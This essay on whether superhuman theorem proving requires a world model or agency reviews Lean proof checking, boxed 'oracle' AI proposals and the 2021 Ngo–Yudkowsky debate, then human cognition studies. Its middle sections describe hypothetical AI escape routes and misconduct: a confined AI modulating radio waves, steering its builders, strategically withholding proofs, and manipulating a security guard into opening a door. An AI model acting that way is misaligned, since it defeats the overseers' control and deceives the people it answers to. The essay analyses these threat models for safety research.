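# Does superhuman mathematics require a world model or agency?

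## What does the question mean, and where did it come from?

A machine has superhuman mathematical ability if it outperforms the best human mathematicians at some stated mathematical task. Writers on AI safety have wondered whether a machine could do this without a world model or agency. A world model is an internal representation that predicts how some environment responds to actions. Agency is roughly the choosing of actions for their effects on an environment, though definitions differ. A machine that has no model of the physical world and pursues no goals in it seems unlikely to be dangerous, but it might still do great work in mathematics.

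In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of famous open problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a September proof for the Navier–Stokes problem and a November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Researchers can therefore now test part of the question on existing systems.

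### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose, for readers who can fill in the gaps. A formal proof is a proof in a fixed logical language, so that a program can check every step. The program that accepts or rejects it is a proof checker. Lean is the one most used today, and the name also covers the language in which people write the proofs. Here is a complete formal proof in Lean, with the statement on the upper line and the proof on the lower:

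```
theorem reorder (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The letters p and q stand for any two statements, and the wedge means "and". The upper line is the claim that, given h, a proof of "p and q", one can prove "q and p". A person sees this at once, but the checker verifies it mechanically. A proof of "q and p" has to be a pair, with a proof of q first and a proof of p second. The right half of h is a proof of q and the left half is a proof of p, so the pair on the lower line has the required form and the checker accepts it. If the halves were in their original order, the checker would find a proof of p where the statement requires a proof of q, and would reject the file. The procedure does not depend on who wrote the lower line, why, or whether they understood it.

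Long proofs work the same way, with many more steps. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) lists the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem among the theorems already formalized. Instead of spelling out every step by hand, most authors write a script of higher-level commands. Lean expands the script into a low-level proof object, which a small piece of code called the kernel then checks. The software that expands the script can be large and full of mistakes without doing much harm, because the kernel rejects a bad proof object. Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion. According to *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), its attraction is that someone who "absolutely distrusts the supplied proof" can write the checker. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the proof object to a certificate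 in cryptography, because a person, a script or an AI can produce it by any means and the same small checker checks it.

Checking a proof in Lean still requires some trust. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and a checker settles only whether the proof is valid. If the formal statement fails to capture the conjecture its writer had in mind, even a flawless proof of it is of little use. The manual also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, and it prescribes a stricter procedure for high-risk cases. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file, a sandbox confines the submitted code while it builds, and checkers outside the sandbox replay an exported copy of the proof and compare what it proves with the trusted statement. Even then, the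 user has to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the sandbox and the comparison tool work, and that no single bug affects all the checkers.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through this routine. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had vetted the formal statement, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics; that dozens of people had compiled the code; that two independent tools had matched the theorem proved against Mathlib's statement; and that several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the exported proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, warns that nobody had yet run the equivalent tests systematically on the machine-made results in the 722 papers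 that OpenAI released in October. Fewer than half of those papers came with Lean code.

### The search for a task both valuable and harmless

The interest in theorem proving grew out of an older worry about whether people could still get anything useful from a machine far more intelligent than themselves if they got its goals wrong. Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2010), described an extreme case in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*. He imagined a genie that is cleverer than all human scientists together and wants to destroy civilization, but is confined to a bottle and can speak only through a filter its owner chooses. A milder proposal was the "Oracle AI", which *Thinking Inside the Box* defines as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. People would still act on its answers, and the paper's abstract acknowledges that even this narrow design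 presents considerable challenges.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue between Alice, who wants a safe machine, and Bob, who finds fault with each design. (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard list of axioms from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows.) Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that it is only as safe as the goals its builders manage to give it, and less useful than an AI that acts. She seals it in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link; he worries that the currents in its transistors might shape the radio waves. She puts it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware or about humans; he points out how much it might deduce from its own code. She limits its answers to a few bits, controls their timing, and proposes to ask it which of two policies is better. Bob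 objects that even this answer could steer the future towards a hostile AI. Finally, Alice has the machine send proofs of theorems chosen in advance to a verifier, which outputs 0 or 1 and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work, but complains that the machine is now useless. Learning that the Riemann hypothesis is provable, Alice's example, would not save the world, and in his own field most of the work is thinking up theorems. But if the machine may also suggest theorems, he distrusts it again, because its suggestions could do much to influence how people build later AIs.

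Alice's last change matters more than the earlier ones. The answer to her policy question also carries very little information, but nobody can check whether it is right. The verifier outputs 1 only if the theorem has a proof, and the machine cannot affect whether a proof exists. The machine still controls whether it hands one over. A later post that builds on the dialogue, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, treats this as a potentially fatal gap, because a machine could withhold proofs to push its questioners towards other questions.

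The same post disputes Bob's complaint about usefulness. If people can write an exact specification for a piece of software or a device, they can ask whether there is a design that meets it and whose description begins with a given string. By repeating the question with longer strings, they can work out the whole design from the certified answers. (Certifying the answer "no" takes a more elaborate exchange of messages between prover and verifier.) This method works only where a specification exists, and the post admits that nobody has one for the problems its author cares about most. So Bob is right about those problems, though "useless" is too strong for the set-up in general.

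The dialogue assumes the worst about the machine's world model and goals, and seeks safety by restricting its output. A more ambitious hope is that a prover might be harmless in itself because it never needed to represent the world or want anything from it. Only this second hope depends on what mathematics requires. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about it in 2021.

### What counts as mathematics

Bob's verdict also turns on which part of mathematics the machine is doing. "Superhuman mathematics" can refer to three different tasks.

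The oracle's task is to prove statements that somebody supplies. The prover, meaning any system that looks for proofs, generates and tests candidate steps until it has a complete proof or reaches its resource limit, a process called proof search. A checker can mark the result without human judgement, so the task is easy to score and train on.

Choosing what to prove, including which definitions and concepts to use, is a different task from proving it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quotes Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields Medalist, on the "infinitely many ways to formulate any piece of math"; in his view, human values govern the choice among them. A proof checker cannot judge that choice, since it accepts dull theorems as readily as deep ones. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) grant that AI has become remarkably good at proving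 theorems, but they fear that a hasty effort to formalize all of mathematics would do lasting damage. Their fear is about how people organize the subject, which more valid proofs would not address.

Mathematics also includes explaining results to people. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who released the Riemann proof, does not yet understand all of its arguments. After OpenAI released a proof about a related family of functions, mathematicians began competing to find the simplest version, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes one that an undergraduate, working with AI models, shortened to three pages. A good explanation depends on what the audience already knows and where it is likely to get lost, so on the face of it, explaining requires some model of people, while proving a given statement does not. A machine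 could be far above human level at proving and mediocre at other mathematical tasks, so a claim about "superhuman mathematics" is hard to assess unless it specifies the task.

### Which world?

"World model" also needs clarifying, because the definition mentions only "some environment". One candidate is the proof environment, which consists of partial proofs and the rules by which a step changes one into another. It doesn't include matter, people or the passage of time. In the example above, the initial task is to prove "q and p". One permitted step splits it into two smaller tasks, proving q and proving p. A prover that can predict this before taking the step has a small model of the proof environment. A better prover might predict that an induction will leave a case it cannot close, or that a certain lemma will make forty later steps unnecessary.

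A model of the physical world predicts things such as what happens to a cup when someone pushes it off a table, or how a reader will respond to an email. A program can model chess without modeling the physical world. It may predict positions twenty moves ahead and have no information about the room the board is in.

Some objects belong to both the proof environment and the physical world. A proof checker is a set of rules in the proof environment, but it is also a program that may have bugs and that runs on a computer somebody owns and can switch off. The prover's own computation belongs to both too, since its search uses time and memory on real hardware. Saying that a prover "has a world model" is therefore not very informative unless we know which environment the model covers. "Agency" also needs clarifying, because it could include or exclude choosing a proof step for its effect on a partial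 proof.

### Three senses of "require"

The word "requires" is at least as unclear as the nouns in the question. "Superhuman mathematics requires a world model" might mean that no procedure could do superhuman mathematics without one. In this in-principle sense, the claim is false for proving given statements. A footnote in *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a procedure that lists all possible proofs in order of length, checks each one, and outputs the first that passes. If a proof exists, the procedure eventually finds it, with no model of anything and no aim beyond running these steps.

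The toy proof above is only 17 characters long, but an alphabet of 50 symbols allows nearly 10^29 strings of that length. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than two trillion years to check them all. Most people who ask what mathematics requires want to know whether any method could work without a world model on computers and budgets that someone might actually have. For a sense of scale, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent which wrote its proofs in Lean settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

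In a further sense, the claim is about what current training methods produce by default. Developers train large language models on huge amounts of human writing, which is full of references to everyday objects and people, and then train them further on tasks such as mathematics. Such a system may well end up with a model of the physical world, whether or not it uses that model in its proofs. The claim in this sense could become false if companies changed their training methods.

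Suppose Anna says superhuman theorem proving requires no model of the physical world, and Bilal says it does. Anna is thinking of an exhaustive listing of proofs, which would find every proof and contains no information about physics. Bilal is thinking of current provers that are language models and can also discuss the weather. Each could accept the other's example without changing their conclusion, because Anna means "in principle" and Bilal means "by default". To have a real dispute, they must settle on one sense. If they ask what is required with feasible resources, they might disagree about whether a prover trained only on formal mathematics, with no human prose, could match the language models using similar resources. A success by such a prover would be strong evidence for Anna's view. Another success by a language model would be much weaker evidence for Bilal's, because it wouldn't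 show whether the model needed its knowledge of the world to prove the theorems.

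## What did Yudkowsky and Ngo disagree about?

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo spent several hours in a chat room arguing about how hard it would be to build a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected it to be extremely hard. Ngo, another AI safety researcher, was less sure, partly because he expected AIs to do most of that work. He wanted to know whether an AI could solve hard intellectual problems without also becoming good at pursuing goals in the world, and he started with theorem proving because it seemed the clearest case.

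Yudkowsky later asked readers not to describe any one point as his "main" argument, because what he says depends on what the other person finds hard to accept. That request is reasonable here, since theorem proving took up only part of the conversation and some of what he said about it supports Ngo's position.

### Ngo's case for a harmless prover

Ngo imagined an AI that learns to prove theorems it is given, perhaps with one program learning to set problems while another learns to solve them. He expected that it could become far better at this than any human without having goals about the real world.

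His reasoning depends on the claim that training strengthens whatever raises a system's score, and that a trait that brings no advantage is unlikely to appear. A prover raises its score by finding more proofs. Wanting to be rich would not help it find them, so it isn't obvious how training would produce that desire.

Humans look like a counterexample, since human mathematicians also have worldly goals. Ngo attributed this to our history. Our ancestors spent their days surviving, not solving maths problems. They also passed on little knowledge through their genes, so each child has to relearn what its parents knew. Ngo thought this "genomic bottleneck" made people more agentic than they would otherwise be. Yudkowsky agreed with both points. Neither has to hold for an AI, because its developers can choose its training tasks and copy what it has learned.

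As evidence, Ngo pointed to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, which could do a variety of reasoning tasks but was not very agentic. He said he would have been much less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex simulated environments before they could reason.

Ngo also thought that mathematics is much more about pattern recognition than running a company is. A chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and coherence over long periods. This part of his case is weaker, because a mathematician who works on one theorem for seven years needs all of those things too. The contrast is more convincing for short proofs, or for a prover that uses a separate program to track its search.

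Ngo could reply that nobody has to train these traits into a machine. He described an AI that learns to run scientific experiments lasting hours or days. It might be very good at finding patterns in the data and still forget what it was doing after a week, because its training never rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky answered with Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo did not find a tenfold extension surprising. A hundredfold extension would have surprised him a little, though he assumed it would happen eventually. It would not have surprised Yudkowsky. On this point they disagreed only about how far abilities extend beyond the training tasks.

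### Yudkowsky's reply: shared machinery

Yudkowsky thought Ngo pictured mathematical ability as more separate from other abilities than it is. He gave his argument in pieces, and it goes roughly as follows.

1. People prove theorems with mental machinery that they also use to chip handaxes and to deal with other people. Evolution never selected them for proving theorems.
2. Part of this machinery is the pursuit of goals. People prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones.
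3. A hard problem contains many subproblems. Training is more likely to find one set of overlapping patterns that handles all of them than a separate solution for each.
4. So if a system learns mathematics by way of such general patterns, it will probably be close to having other abilities as well, including the ability to manipulate people.

Proving that the square root of 2 is irrational illustrates the second step. A student usually shows first that a whole number is even whenever its square is even, and wants this result only because the main proof needs it. Someone who collects flint to make an axe is also doing one thing for the sake of another.

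But the example shows only that the two activities have the same general structure. A thirty-line program can break a goal into subgoals without being any closer to manipulating people. Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim that high-level mathematics requires a very general version of this skill, and he didn't describe that version in detail. He said he had little luck explaining it and that people might need homework exercises to grasp it. His third step is also a prediction about training, for which he gave reasons but no direct test.

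Yudkowsky did offer some indirect evidence. In an earlier debate, the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need a lot of separate training for separate domains. Yudkowsky had replied that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", and GPT-3 then turned out to be simpler in design and more general than even he had argued. This is evidence against Hanson's view, but it counts less against Ngo, who accepted it and pointed out that GPT-3's generality had come without much agency. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 had memorized huge numbers of shallow patterns and so had not learned the deep ones he was talking about. If that's right, GPT-3 is weak evidence about what happens when a system does learn them.

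Yudkowsky also argued that anyone who doesn't know how theorem proving works will predictably underestimate its overlap with other skills. Ngo replied that ignorance can cause the opposite mistake, because people lump abilities together when they don't know the mechanisms. Yudkowsky agreed, giving the example that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the separate brain areas that serve them, would be too quick to assume that any mind that can see can also hear. Since ignorance can lead to either mistake, this argument doesn't favour either side.

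### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky explained why he expected abilities to come bundled by comparing them to driving cars of different colours. He said it is very hard to build a system that is good at driving red cars but couldn't drive blue ones after a few alterations. Developers might train a system to refuse to drive blue cars, but they could hardly expect it to be unable to drive them just because it was trained only on red ones.

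Yudkowsky was predicting what the usual training methods would find first, not claiming that a red-car driver must ever drive a blue car or think about one. Three days later he granted that a driver unable to handle blue cars is possible in principle. When Ngo summarized him as saying that an AI "will need to" search in a general way, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs. Because his claim is about what happens by default, a machine that lists every possible proof does not refute it.

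The comparison does show that a system can have an ability it has never used, so the fact that a prover has never manipulated anyone is poor evidence that it couldn't. Training it only on theorems also isn't enough to show that it can do only theorems.

However, the comparison doesn't show that proving theorems and manipulating people are as similar as driving two cars that differ only in their paint. To talk a security guard into opening a door, a prover that receives statements in Lean and returns lines of Lean would have to understand English, know that guards worry about losing their jobs, and predict how this one will react to a story about a forgotten pass. None of that is in its training data. Some habits might carry over, such as breaking a task into parts or giving up on an approach that isn't working. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much of the whole skill these habits make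 up, and using the car comparison means assuming an answer to that question.

Other tasks show that the distance can be large. Yudkowsky readily agreed that AI systems already outperformed people at quite a few tasks without having a search general enough even to try to take over the world. He had said in 2008 that a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 later did this without being anything like a general intelligence, and he admitted that he could not have predicted that.

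Ngo's written summary of the discussion includes a more plausible version of the worry. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah and can learn mathematics quickly, so perhaps an AI trained on mathematics could quickly learn other things. Such a prover couldn't manipulate the guard yet, but it would need less training to learn how than a system starting from nothing. The danger would then depend on what else the prover learns from, which its developers can partly control.

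### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky made several concessions about theorem proving, and together they go a long way towards Ngo's conclusion.

In one thought experiment, Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture. Roughly, this conjecture says that if two whole numbers share no factors and are both divisible by high powers of primes, their sum usually isn't. He said a plausible plan would then be to build a "shallow mind" that memorized a great many fairly shallow proof patterns through self-play (practising on problems it sets itself) and searched very deeply. It would never abstract mathematics as deeply as people do. He was not sure this would work, but nothing in his picture of intelligence ruled it out.

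Ngo replied that he meant an AI that understands mathematics more deeply than humans do and perhaps understands nothing else. So they agreed that a superhuman prover might be harmless if it relied only on memory and search, but disagreed about one with real mathematical insight.

Yudkowsky conceded something similar about how a prover might be organized. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, a neural network suggests promising moves, and a separate search procedure written by programmers explores where they lead. A prover could have the same structure, with a network suggesting proof steps and an outer program deciding which partial proofs to extend. He thought the outer program might be powerful enough "without being reflective", that is, without examining its own thinking. In that case, he thought it would plausibly be much easier to build a machine that was superhuman at formal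 theorem proving but not agentic, though he allowed that reality might turn out otherwise.

He also thought that any sufficiently superhuman skill was likely to generalize to taking over the world, if the system grew out of the methods of the time. He expected abilities to spread more slowly from theorem proving than from other tasks, so this would plausibly happen later, at a higher level of ability. This was on the condition that the network did only pattern recognition and the search was kept separate, and he warned that even this design was not safe in general. He was fairly relaxed about an AGI that had trained only on subjects like mathematics and reached the level of a "village idiot", but more worried about one at Einstein's level.

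Much of the remaining disagreement was about what such a prover would be good for. Yudkowsky was looking for a "pivotal act", meaning a single use of AI that would stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He said that if a machine-readable proof could do that, finding it would immediately become the obvious line of research, but he didn't know of any such proof. He also specified that the AI should not have to explain its theorems to humans, so his concessions cover proving given statements but not explaining the results. Neither man said much about an AI that chooses which theorems to prove.

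Ngo used theorem proving as a stand-in for science, including research on AI safety. Yudkowsky gave three reasons why science is riskier than theorem proving. Humans have to judge scientific results, whereas a program can check a formal proof. A scientist forms hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model that world. And designing an experiment means looking for actions that will have particular effects. He thought an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would fall somewhere between theorem proving and science.

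Ngo saw this as a matter of degree, since some physics problems are hardly distinguishable from mathematics and an AI might reason only a little about its effects on the world. Yudkowsky thought the amount of such reasoning mattered less than the abilities needed to do any of it. He said that if you asked people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine, you might as well ask for a hundred million. Almost all the difficulty of vaccines lies in making the first one, so the point is fair there, but it is less clear that reasoning about cause and effect works the same way. Ngo thought the training data might determine how much of it an AI learned. They also disagreed about whether an AI might start to model itself by accident, which Ngo considered very unlikely unless its training pushed it that way.

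### Is good theorem proving almost AGI?

Nate Soares, who moderated the discussion and also worked at MIRI, made a much bolder claim. He had put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85%, partly because AI had already done most of the things that people once said it couldn't do. Theorem proving was an exception, but Soares thought that "good" theorem proving was "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already". The passage appears as background on AGI timelines in the introduction to another chat transcript from the same month, in which Yudkowsky answered questions from invited guests. Yudkowsky probably didn't share this view, since his concessions to Ngo are hard to reconcile with it. He accepted that an AI that proved the ABC conjecture through memory and search might be nowhere near general intelligence, even though it would be a very good theorem prover by any ordinary standard.

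The two positions are compatible if "good" means something like "with deep understanding", and Soares did say that "bad" versions don't count. But that makes his claim hard to test, because if a narrow prover solved a famous problem, a defender could always say it had done so in the bad way. Testing the claim requires a standard for good theorem proving that people can apply before they know whether the system is general.

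### Could a prover solve the alignment problem?

Yudkowsky had said he would welcome a theorem whose proof could save the world. In the same chat transcript, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed making AI safe by running only software that comes with a proof of good behaviour. He was optimistic about finding the proofs because GPT-f, an early prover built on a language model, could already prove 56% of the theorems in Metamath, a formal library of about 38,000. Yudkowsky asked what the safety theorem would be. He could see how to prove facts about rounding errors inside a neural network, but not how to get from there to the claim that the AI won't kill anyone.

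In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a discussion thread from the following March, a commenter made a more specific proposal about inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained AI to pursue the goal its developers intended. The commenter suspected that this was a mathematical problem about certain kinds of functions, even if nobody yet knew how to state it. If so, a strong enough prover could solve it without knowing anything about people or the universe.

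One reply explained the difficulty with a function f of this type:

f : (A → O) → A

Here A is a set of actions and O a set of outcomes. The function f takes a description of which action leads to which outcome and returns an action. Suppose the actions are taking an umbrella and leaving it at home, and in the description, taking it keeps you dry and leaving it gets you wet. A good f returns "take it". It is easy to prove that some f always picks the best action according to the description, because f can check every action and choose the best. The proof doesn't establish whether the description is correct, or whether being dry is what matters today. According to the reply, most of the work in the real world is writing the description and judging the outcomes. Anyone who could define "aligned" mathematically would have solved most of the problem and probably wouldn't need the prover.

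This is a strong objection to the proposal, but it doesn't show that the prover itself needs a world model. To prove that the robot butler in Omohundro's example never leaves the house, someone has to describe the house, the robot and its movements in formal terms. The prover can then treat that description like any other set of assumptions. The knowledge of the world is in the statement, and people have to put it there correctly.

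The commenter had asked whether the problem was that nobody could state the right theorem, that a proof wouldn't help much, or that the search for a proof would itself be dangerous. The answer in another reply was the first, with "a light side order" of the danger from the search. The commenter then asked whether a prover might at least find a way to make an AI reliably pursue a given goal, even a bad one. The thread ends without an answer.

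### Claims that evidence could settle

Several of the claims can be tested, but no experiment can show that something is impossible in principle, and none will settle whether a pivotal act made only of mathematics exists.

- An AI that trains on nothing but formal mathematics can outdo the best mathematicians at proving given statements. Even a success would not yet show that the AI had no goals, which researchers would have to check separately.
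- Strong provers work by shallow patterns and search. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on a rough test for shallowness, which is to give the system problems slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails.
- Learning to prove theorems makes it easier to learn unrelated skills. Researchers could train one network on proofs and leave a similar one untrained, then count how many examples each needs before it can, say, negotiate a price. If the numbers are about the same, the shared-machinery argument is in trouble, at least for networks of that kind.
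- Abilities spread more slowly from theorem proving than from programming or science. The same experiment would work here, provided the networks being compared are equally good at their original tasks.
- An AI whose training tasks last a few hours will lose track of what it is doing over a few weeks. Developers can test this by letting it run.
- People use the same mental machinery for theorems, tools and each other. Brain scans and studies of patients with brain damage bear on this, though a machine might still prove theorems in some other way.

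## What do studies of human mathematicians show?

Yudkowsky's argument for shared machinery starts from the claim that people prove theorems with abilities that evolved for making tools and dealing with one another. Neuroscientists and psychologists have studied mathematicians at work, though usually to answer other questions, such as whether mathematics grew out of language. Their results support part of the claim. Most of the evidence is about number, space and the control of one's own thinking, and very little is about dealing with people.

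### Mathematicians in a brain scanner

*Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016) compared 15 professional mathematicians with 15 equally educated humanities specialists. Participants lay in an MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, and listened to 90 short statements. Of these, 72 were about algebra, analysis, geometry and topology, and 18 were about nature and history, such as the claim that the ancient Greeks enslaved citizens who couldn't pay their debts. A third of the statements were true, a third were false, and a third were grammatical but meaningless. After each statement, participants had four seconds to think before pressing a button to classify it.

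The mathematicians got 63% of the mathematical statements right and 65% of the non-mathematical ones, so the two kinds were about equally hard for them. The humanities specialists got 64% of the non-mathematical statements right but only 37% of the mathematical ones, where guessing would give 33%.

When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, they activated parts of the parietal, temporal and frontal lobes on both sides of the brain. All four branches of mathematics activated these regions, with a little extra activity for geometry. Statements about history and nature activated different regions. Language areas responded while people listened to the statements, but contributed almost nothing once the mathematicians began to think about the mathematics. Simple subtractions such as 7 − 2, and even the sight of numerals, activated the same regions as advanced mathematics, although the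 advanced statements avoided mentioning numbers directly.

Amalric and Dehaene conclude that advanced mathematics and basic number sense share a brain circuit that doesn't depend on language. Part of that circuit is present in infants and untrained monkeys, so it is much older than mathematics. In his lecture slides, Dehaene (2017) says that high-level mathematics "recycles" areas involved in time, number and space. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that people reuse older abilities. But a sense of number and space is already close to mathematics, and a machine with that sense would not be much closer to being able to persuade a security guard to let it in.

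Another result is more helpful to Yudkowsky. The regions that Amalric and Dehaene found coincide with the multiple-demand system, which is active in many kinds of effortful problem-solving, so mathematicians may be using a general-purpose problem solver. Amalric and Dehaene doubt that the system is fully general, because even the easiest mathematical statements activated it more than the hardest non-mathematical ones did. However, judging a non-mathematical statement about Greek debtors mostly takes knowledge of history rather than problem-solving. Nobody in the scanner had to plan an action or predict what another person would do, so the experiment didn't test whether mathematics uses the same brain mechanisms as those tasks.

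Even when two skills use the same brain region, improving one may not improve the other. In the mathematicians, part of the right temporal lobe responded less to pictures of faces than it did in the humanities specialists, and a region on the left responded more to formulas. Learning to read similarly shifts part of the visual cortex towards letters and away from faces. Amalric and Dehaene don't know whether mathematical training causes the difference they found, or whether the difference affects behaviour. If mathematics does take over tissue used for recognising faces, the two skills compete for it, and getting better at one is no reason to expect improvement in the other.

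A scan also can't show that a task needs the regions it activates, and studies of brain damage are more informative about that. Amalric and Dehaene cite earlier studies of patients who had lost almost all their language, or much of their knowledge of what words mean, but could still understand numbers and manipulate algebraic expressions. Vision seems unnecessary too. Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018), in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, found that blind mathematicians use much the same network as sighted ones. So some abilities that look essential to mathematics aren't, even for people, though blind mathematicians still know space through touch and movement, and children may still need language to learn mathematics in the first place.

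The origin of the link between arithmetic and advanced mathematics is less clear. The neuroscientist Daniel Ansari, quoted in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, said that learning arithmetic might lay the foundation for advanced mathematics, or becoming an expert might change how a person does arithmetic. He suggested teaching advanced mathematics to non-mathematicians to find out. Four seconds is also very short compared with the search for a proof. *Math on cortex*, a study of experts' brain activity during long mathematical demonstrations, argues that short and simple tasks may miss frontal processes that matter in harder mathematics. If so, the scans may not have captured the planning that Yudkowsky was talking about.

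### Infinity as a journey with an end

In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive psychologist Rafael Núñez make the broader claim that people are born able to recognize very small numbers at a glance, and that virtually all other mathematical ideas are metaphors that ultimately rest on bodily experience. They say, for example, that we understand addition by thinking of putting collections of objects together. If they are right, almost all human mathematics depends on knowledge of the physical world.

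Infinity is a hard case for this theory because nobody has ever come across an infinite collection of objects. Lakoff and Núñez explain it with what they call the Basic Metaphor of Infinity. An endless process has a beginning and intermediate stages, like a walk to a door, but no end. They think we understand it by imagining an end anyway, like the arrival at the door.

One example from the book starts with a semicircle on top of a line segment of length 1, with the segment as its diameter. The semicircle has length π/2, or about 1.57. It is then replaced with two semicircles side by side, each half as wide and half as long, so their total length is still 1.57. Those two are replaced with four, then eight, and so on, and the bumps get lower every time. There is no last stage, but it's easy to imagine the curve finally becoming the flat segment.

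The mathematician Bonnie Gold, who reviewed the book for the Mathematical Association of America, used this example to show a gap in the theory. The curve has length 1.57 at every stage, but the flat segment has length 1. So the final state has some of the properties the stages lead us to expect and lacks others, and we can't tell which from the metaphor. Lakoff and Núñez replied that asking exactly how we get from the stages to the final state treats a metaphor as a literal process.

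That may be a fair reply about psychology, but a mathematician still has to know which properties carry over. The standard definition of a limit provides a way to work it out:

A sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … has the limit L if, for every ε > 0, there is a number N such that |xₙ − L| < ε for all n > N.

For example, the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … has the limit 0. If someone picks ε = 0.01, then N = 100 works, because every later term is less than 0.01 from 0. In the semicircle example, the heights of the bumps have the limit 0. The lengths of the curves are 1.57, 1.57, 1.57, …, so their limit is 1.57. This resolves the paradox, because the definition doesn't imply that the length of the final curve equals the limit of the lengths.

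The formal definition of a limit doesn't involve motion, either. Lakoff and Núñez acknowledge this, and complain that the definition fails to capture the idea of approaching a limit, which they regard as the way people really think. Their complaint weakens the case that a machine would need the bodily idea of motion, because if the definition leaves out motion, a formal proof about limits doesn't have to mention it. The idea may help people find the proof, and a machine without it might have to search longer, but that doesn't mean the machine needs it.

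Critics also questioned the book's accuracy. Gold objected to its talk of a "first infinitesimal". An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive number. Halving or doubling one gives another, so none can be the first. Lakoff and Núñez admitted to some sloppy passages but defended this one as a description of how the metaphor works. The reviewer for American Scientist (2001) thought they had gone a considerable way towards founding a cognitive science of mathematics, but that serious mathematical errors marred the book.

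The lack of evidence is a bigger problem for this question. To explain the idea that parallel lines meet at infinity, Lakoff and Núñez describe an endless series of taller and taller triangles. They concede that no experiment shows that people think of it this way. Some people might instead picture a railway line running to the horizon, or rely on the textbook definition. Gold added that the theory is compatible with the view that mathematical facts exist independently of us, since it explains only how people come to understand them. For the same reason, the theory leaves open how a machine might prove them.

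### Knowing when to give up

Yudkowsky's argument relies more on the pursuit of goals than on number and space, and there is good evidence that pursuing goals matters in human mathematics. The classic account is *How to Solve It* (1945), by the mathematician George Pólya. ASCD's *How Did You Solve It?* summarizes his steps as understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out, and looking back at the answer and the method. Pólya also described many heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as working backwards from the goal or trying special cases.

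In *Learning to think mathematically*, Schoenfeld reports on more than a hundred videotapes he collected of students working on unfamiliar problems. In about 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck with it whatever happened. His slides, posted on a University of British Columbia website as CWSEI's *Learning to Think Mathematically*, describe two students who had to find the largest triangle that fits inside a circle. They guessed correctly that it has three equal sides, and began to calculate its area. Twenty minutes later, Schoenfeld asked how knowing the area would help them, and they couldn't say. It wouldn't have helped much, because the area of one triangle doesn't show that all the others are smaller.

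Schoenfeld also filmed a mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem. The mathematician spent more than half his time making sense of the problem before committing to a method. He commented on his progress, saying for instance that he didn't know where to start. He could recall fewer of the relevant facts than most of the students, and he had plenty of bad ideas, but he dropped them when they led nowhere. Unlike the great majority of the students, he solved the problem.

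Students can learn to do this. In Schoenfeld's problem-solving course, he walked around the room and asked students what they were doing, why they were doing it, and how it would help them. At first they had no answers. By the end of the term they habitually discussed these questions before he asked. Fewer than 20% of their attempts now followed the pattern of choosing an approach quickly and never reconsidering it, and they solved more problems. The course taught other things too, so the improvement may have had several causes. But it makes sense that reconsidering would help, because a student who abandons a bad approach after eight minutes has twelve minutes left to find a good one.

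This monitoring requires a self-model, meaning information about one's own abilities, resource use or state that one uses. The mathematician had to notice that he was stuck, but he didn't need information about the building he was in or how to influence the person filming him. Schoenfeld's course also suggests that the monitoring and the mathematical ideas can come from different minds, since he did some of the monitoring for his students until they learned to do it themselves.

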